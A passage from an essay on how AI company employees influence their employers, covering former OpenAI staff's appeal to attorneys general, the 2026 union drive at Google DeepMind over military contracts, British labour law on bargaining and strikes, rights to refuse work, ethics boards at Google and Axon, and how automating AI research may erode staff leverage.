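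Former employees had a more visible result in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to free its business from its non-profit's control. The plan needed approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reports that nine former employees joined Geoffrey Hinton and other experts in asking the attorneys general to stop it. Twelve former employees had already asked a federal judge to hear their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

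In early May, less than two weeks after the letter, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, a decision it said it had made after talks with both attorneys general. Charities, unions and Musk had also fought the plan, so the former employees were only partly responsible for the outcome. They could no longer threaten to quit, but they got much of what they wanted by appealing to officials who could refuse permission. The non-profit's control later proved to consist mainly of a right to appoint directors, which is weaker than the former employees had hoped.

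Regulators usually keep whistleblowers' reports confidential, so the public might never hear of other successes, such as a report that led a company to quietly fix a dangerous model.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Staff who object to a lawful contract have little to report to a regulator, so some at DeepMind in London have turned to a union. They began organising after Google dropped its promises about weapons and surveillance in February 2025. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would oblige Google to negotiate. Only union members voted, according to Fortune (2026), so the figure doesn't show what most of the staff wanted.

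The CWU and a second union, Unite, then asked Google to recognise them as representatives of about 1,000 employees. Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Staff in London Launch Union Drive Over Military AI Deals* lists three demands: a restored ban on AI weapons and mass-surveillance tools, independent ethics oversight, and the right of employees to refuse projects on moral grounds. The organisers also want Google to stop the American and Israeli armed forces from using its AI, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*.

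Google refused to recognise the unions but offered talks through a state-backed conciliation service (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). The talks produced no agreement, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot whose result binds the company. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in *WIRED*, quotes a CWU official's complaint that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith throughout.

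By early December, the ballot had not taken place and the unions had not won recognition. Steinhorn puts the number of staff at 1,200 and writes that a simple majority of those voting would be enough. Organisers told her that managers had become more cautious since Liguori's resignation. A change in British law has also made recruiting easier. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google agreed in November to let a third union, Prospect, into its offices.

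### Whether a union can bargain over military work

DeepMind's managers argue that a union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. They are largely right about what the law requires. When a British union wins recognition through the Central Arbitration Committee, the employer must negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but can refuse to discuss anything else.

The union could try to win more by threatening to strike, but British law protects a strike only if it is mainly about employment matters, such as working conditions or who does which job. In 1977, a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC's pictures of the FA Cup final from reaching apartheid South Africa. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute, so the law didn't protect the action. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the union could have asked for a contract term excusing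 its members from such broadcasts, and that a dispute over this term would have qualified as a trade dispute. In 1982, a judge in the House of Lords doubted that a union could turn a political objection into an employment dispute so easily.

If Denning was right, DeepMind staff would have a stronger legal case for a right to refuse military projects than for a demand that Google cancel its Pentagon agreement. American law similarly requires employers to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, but usually not over which customers they serve. Few American technology workers could use even these bargaining rights, since, according to Steinhorn, 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs are in unions.

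Unionised workers have sometimes blocked a military use of their work without any right to bargain over it. In 1974, engineers at a Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, Scotland, refused to service jet engines for the Chilean air force, which had bombed the presidential palace during a coup the year before. The engines sat in the yard for about four years, until someone took them away one night. The engineers held the engines and had skills that Chile couldn't easily find elsewhere, whereas Google can move software work to another office if staff refuse to do it.

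### The right to refuse and ethics boards

A right to refuse would let employees act on their objections without resigning. British doctors and nurses have such a right for abortions, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that it covers only hands-on participation, not tasks such as supervising other staff. AI companies would find it even harder to say who is taking part. An engineer could refuse to adapt Gemini for a targeting system. But if she improves the general model's reasoning, the Pentagon benefits along with everyone else, and she has no separate military project to refuse.

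The right to refuse a project would also protect employees' consciences more than it would change how customers use their work, because managers could give the project to someone else. It could delay a use if nearly everyone with the necessary skill refused, as the nine Google engineers did in 2018 when managers wanted an air gap for secret military work.

Independent ethics boards could in principle judge a whole contract, but most have only been able to advise. In 2019, Google announced an outside council on AI and dissolved it about a week later, after employees objected to one of its members. The board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had more success. That year, Axon accepted its advice not to put face recognition on the cameras. In June 2022, it announced plans for drones armed with Tasers to stop school shootings, although most of the board had opposed even a limited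 trial with police. Nine of the 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project within days.

Axon later stopped holding back on face recognition, and by December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing the company's body cameras equipped with the technology. The board's advice had probably delayed this use by several years.

### When AI does more of the research

Staff can bargain only while their employer needs them, and AI companies are automating more of their own research, though it is hard to measure how much. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusions about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. If so, the leverage of staff could start to change long before AI can do their whole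 jobs.

If AI can do more of the work, a company can lose more people before it falls behind. OpenAI's directors gave way in 2023 because the company couldn't operate without nine-tenths of its staff. If AI agents could have kept its products running for a few months, the directors might have held out and hired replacements. A company that needs fewer researchers can also pay each of them more and choose people who don't object to its plans. Whistleblower laws become less useful too, because fewer employees see the experiments closely enough to notice a danger.

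But the people who remain may be harder to replace. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half deciding what to try and judging the results. Even if AI makes the coding instant, they can at most double their output, because they still have to do the other half. A commenter made this calculation in reply to a post by Kwa, a METR researcher. In general, if people must still do a share *h* of the original work, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/*h*.

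If *h* is 10%, a company could produce with 100 researchers what once took 1,000. Each person who left would then reduce the company's output by 1% instead of 0.1%, at least until a replacement had learned the job. A hundred people can also organise more easily than a thousand.

This advantage would last only until AI could do the remaining tenth as well. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable. Any protections they win would also have to remain in force once they had less leverage. In Britain, an agreement between a union and an employer isn't legally binding unless it says so in writing, so a right to refuse military work would be safer in each employee's own contract.
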